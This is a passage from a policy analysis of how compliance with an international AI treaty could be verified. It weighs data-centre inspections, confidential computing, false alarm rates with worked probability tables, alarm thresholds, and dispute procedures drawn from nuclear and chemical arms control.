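Inspectors could also investigate an alarm without seeing the secrets themselves. Scher and Thiergart's earlier MIRI report suggests that data centres keep a register of what their chips have done, and that inspectors re-run parts of the declared work in a data centre both sides trust. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, adds a technique called confidential computing. Both sides approve a program beforehand, and security features in the chips let it examine the data without showing them to anyone. If the program finds a problem, human assessors could take over. The inspected state would have reason to worry about this step, because the assessors would remember what they saw. The automated check is not yet secure either, since a state with physical access to the hardware might break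 its protections.

A visit might expose less than expected. Harack and colleagues think that an inspector who walked through a data centre without instruments would see little beyond the layout, equipment and connections they came to see. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would limit inspectors to randomly chosen chips or racks, to check the monitoring devices for tampering. The choice of site may be the greater danger, because a government could demand a challenge inspection of a building that interests it for other reasons.

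Baker and colleagues write that, as a doubt persists, inspectors could ask for an explanation, concentrate their checks on the suspicious site, use more intrusive methods and, in extreme cases, demand that the state switch off some of its chips during the inquiry. They also list partial penalties for ambiguous findings, so that a state cannot hide one large violation among many small doubts. Such penalties are risky because a compliant country with thousands of sites would accumulate ambiguous findings too, and being penalized for them would make compliance less attractive.

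### Two checks in a row

Suppose that every alarm leads to a private data check, and that this check wrongly confirms 2% of false alarms. Ten false alarms a day then become

10 × 0.02 × 365 = 73 a year

If the alarm and the data check each catch 95% of violations, together they catch 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. The table also includes an on-site inspection that wrongly confirms 1% of the remaining false alarms and catches 95% of violations. Both inspection figures are invented.

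| Evidence so far | False alarms left per year | Violations caught | Share that are real if one site is in violation | Share that are real if there is a 10% chance of one violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm only | 3,650 | 95% | 9% | 1% |
| Alarm and data check | 73 | 90% | 82% | 31% |
| Alarm, data check and inspection | 0.7 | 86% | 99.8% | 98% |

The data check removes nearly all the false alarms but leads to a few more missed violations. If a violation seemed unlikely to begin with, a confirmed alarm is still more likely to be false than real, so a government that weighed both errors equally should inspect before accusing anyone. The MIRI draft might not allow enough inspections for that, because it permits 20 a year in each country, and a country with half of the world's sites would have about 36 of the 73 confirmed false alarms.

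All these figures assume that the checks err independently. Suppose that one of the ten daily false alarms comes from the same innocent job every day, and that this job also looks like training in the data check. That job alone would produce 365 confirmed false alarms a year, and the total would rise from 73 to about 431. The share of violations caught depends less on independence. If each check catches 95%, the two together must catch between 90% and 95%, however their errors are related. But a state that was cheating would prepare its records for the data check. If forged records reduced that check's detection probability to 60%, the two steps would catch only 57% of violations.

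*Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026) describes a similar procedure for the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. Inspecting satellites would direct a beam at other satellites and look for signs of a warhead. The paper's estimate is that a false alarm probability of 1 in 1,000 would produce at most about ten false alarms, each of which would lead to a second inspection from closer range or with a stronger dose. The procedure would have a 90% chance of finding a single warhead. A closer look with the same method reduces noise but not bias. In an AI agreement, a power reading and a record of computations are different kinds of evidence, so their errors are more likely to be independent, though nobody has measured this.

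### A low threshold or a high one

The best argument for a low alarm threshold is that a finished AI model can be copied in secret. The Soviet Union could still tear down its illegal radar years after the United States discovered it, but a government cannot reliably recall every copy of a model. If inspectors discover a training run only after the model has been copied, they have provided what Daley calls "information, not a warning". In Gan's model of an AI pause, nothing can reverse a secret programme once it has succeeded, and only a timely finding lets the other country decide whether to resume its own work.

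Those who prefer a high threshold can argue that each needless inspection exposes secrets and wastes working hours, and that a mistaken accusation might damage the agreement. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) analyses an arrangement in which everybody cooperates until the first alarm and nobody does afterwards. In the model, which assumes no false alarms, the threat of losing cooperation can keep states honest. With ten false alarms a day, cooperation would probably end on the first day. Even if a mistaken accusation had only a 5% chance of ending the agreement in any year, the chance of losing it within ten years would be 40%.

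A mistake could also lead to violence, because the MIRI draft lets a state sabotage, seize or bomb another country's AI hardware as a last resort if there is "credible evidence" of a forbidden project. The authors hope the draft's short deadlines will persuade states to wait for the council's ruling, but admit that no agreement can force them to.

Part of this dispute disappears if an alarm leads only to a private check, because the alarm threshold can then be low while the standard for an accusation stays high. The rest comes from different assumptions.

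Harack and colleagues think a few years of serious work could produce checks that protect secrets, but Daley calls it "conjecture" that such checks can work against a determined state. If Daley's doubts are justified, even the first check after an alarm could expose secrets, so there should be fewer alarms.

Under the MIRI draft, getting an answer and access to a site could take six days, plus the time the council needs to decide, for which the inspection and dispute articles set no deadline. That delay is acceptable for a 100-day training run but not for a one-week run. The inspected state may also want delay, because withholding its records for a while eases its fears about security.

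The proposals differ most in how much harm a missed violation would do. Daley imagines an agreement that permits large training runs as long as states declare them, so a missed run would be an unpleasant surprise. Scher and colleagues believe that a single successful violation could lead to human extinction. O'Neill's rule for accusations implies that they should act on much weaker evidence than Daley, even if they agreed with him about every error rate.

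### Procedures that would limit the harm

| Procedure | Tried elsewhere | For an AI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds agreed beforehand | Yes, in nuclear safeguards | Only proposed |
| Routine visits | Yes, by the IAEA and under the INF Treaty | Only proposed |
| Deadlines for answers | Yes, in the Chemical Weapons Convention | Only proposed |
| Trial runs to measure error rates | Yes, for the nuclear test ban | Small laboratory tests; joint trials only proposed |
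| A way to withdraw a charge | Only case by case, as after the Kara Sea earthquake | Proposed only in part |

If states agree on thresholds beforehand, a government cannot lower the standard of evidence when it wants to accuse a particular rival. But a violator can use a published threshold to work out how much it can hide. The parties could therefore agree on the false alarm probability and keep some of the test data secret, as Harack and colleagues recommend. They would have to revise the thresholds often, because AI capabilities change on a cycle that Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate at six to 24 months. The MIRI draft schedules a review conference only every three years, although its technical body could change definitions sooner.

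If inspectors regularly visit large data centres, they can look into an alarm on their next routine visit without accusing anyone or drawing attention to the alarm. Inspectors had regular access of this kind under the INF Treaty, when thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers data centre inspections feasible now, but notes that they take a lot of labour and cannot replace continuous monitoring.

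Deadlines limit how long a compliant state remains under suspicion and how long a violator can stall. But they guarantee only a reply. Russia, for example, met the Chemical Weapons Convention's deadline for answering questions about the Navalny poisoning by replying with questions of its own.

Trial runs would replace guesses about error rates with measurements. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades testing methods that later became part of the test ban's monitoring system. Daley wants AI companies, chip makers and government agencies to do similar work in much shorter cycles, perhaps starting with unofficial exercises.

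Such trials must include known violations, as Kimpson's experiments on a single chip show. One badly prepared version of the monitor raised no false alarms on declared work but missed all 188 episodes of hidden training, while the properly prepared version caught every one. Running some training openly revealed the fault, because the badly prepared monitor missed that too. This test doesn't reveal every fault, however. When Kimpson added a little training to the recordings used to set the threshold, the monitor still caught open training but completely missed one disguised form.

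It is least clear how a government would withdraw a charge. Under the MIRI draft, a state that takes action against a suspected project must say publicly what would make it stop, and must stop once the coalition certifies that the forbidden activities "have ceased", the suspected state gives up the hardware, or the acting state decides the threat is over. None of these conditions clears a state that never broke the agreement, and certifying that its violation has "ceased" would imply that there had been one. The agreement could instead require an accuser to say in advance what evidence would show the charge was wrong, and to withdraw it publicly if inspectors found that evidence.
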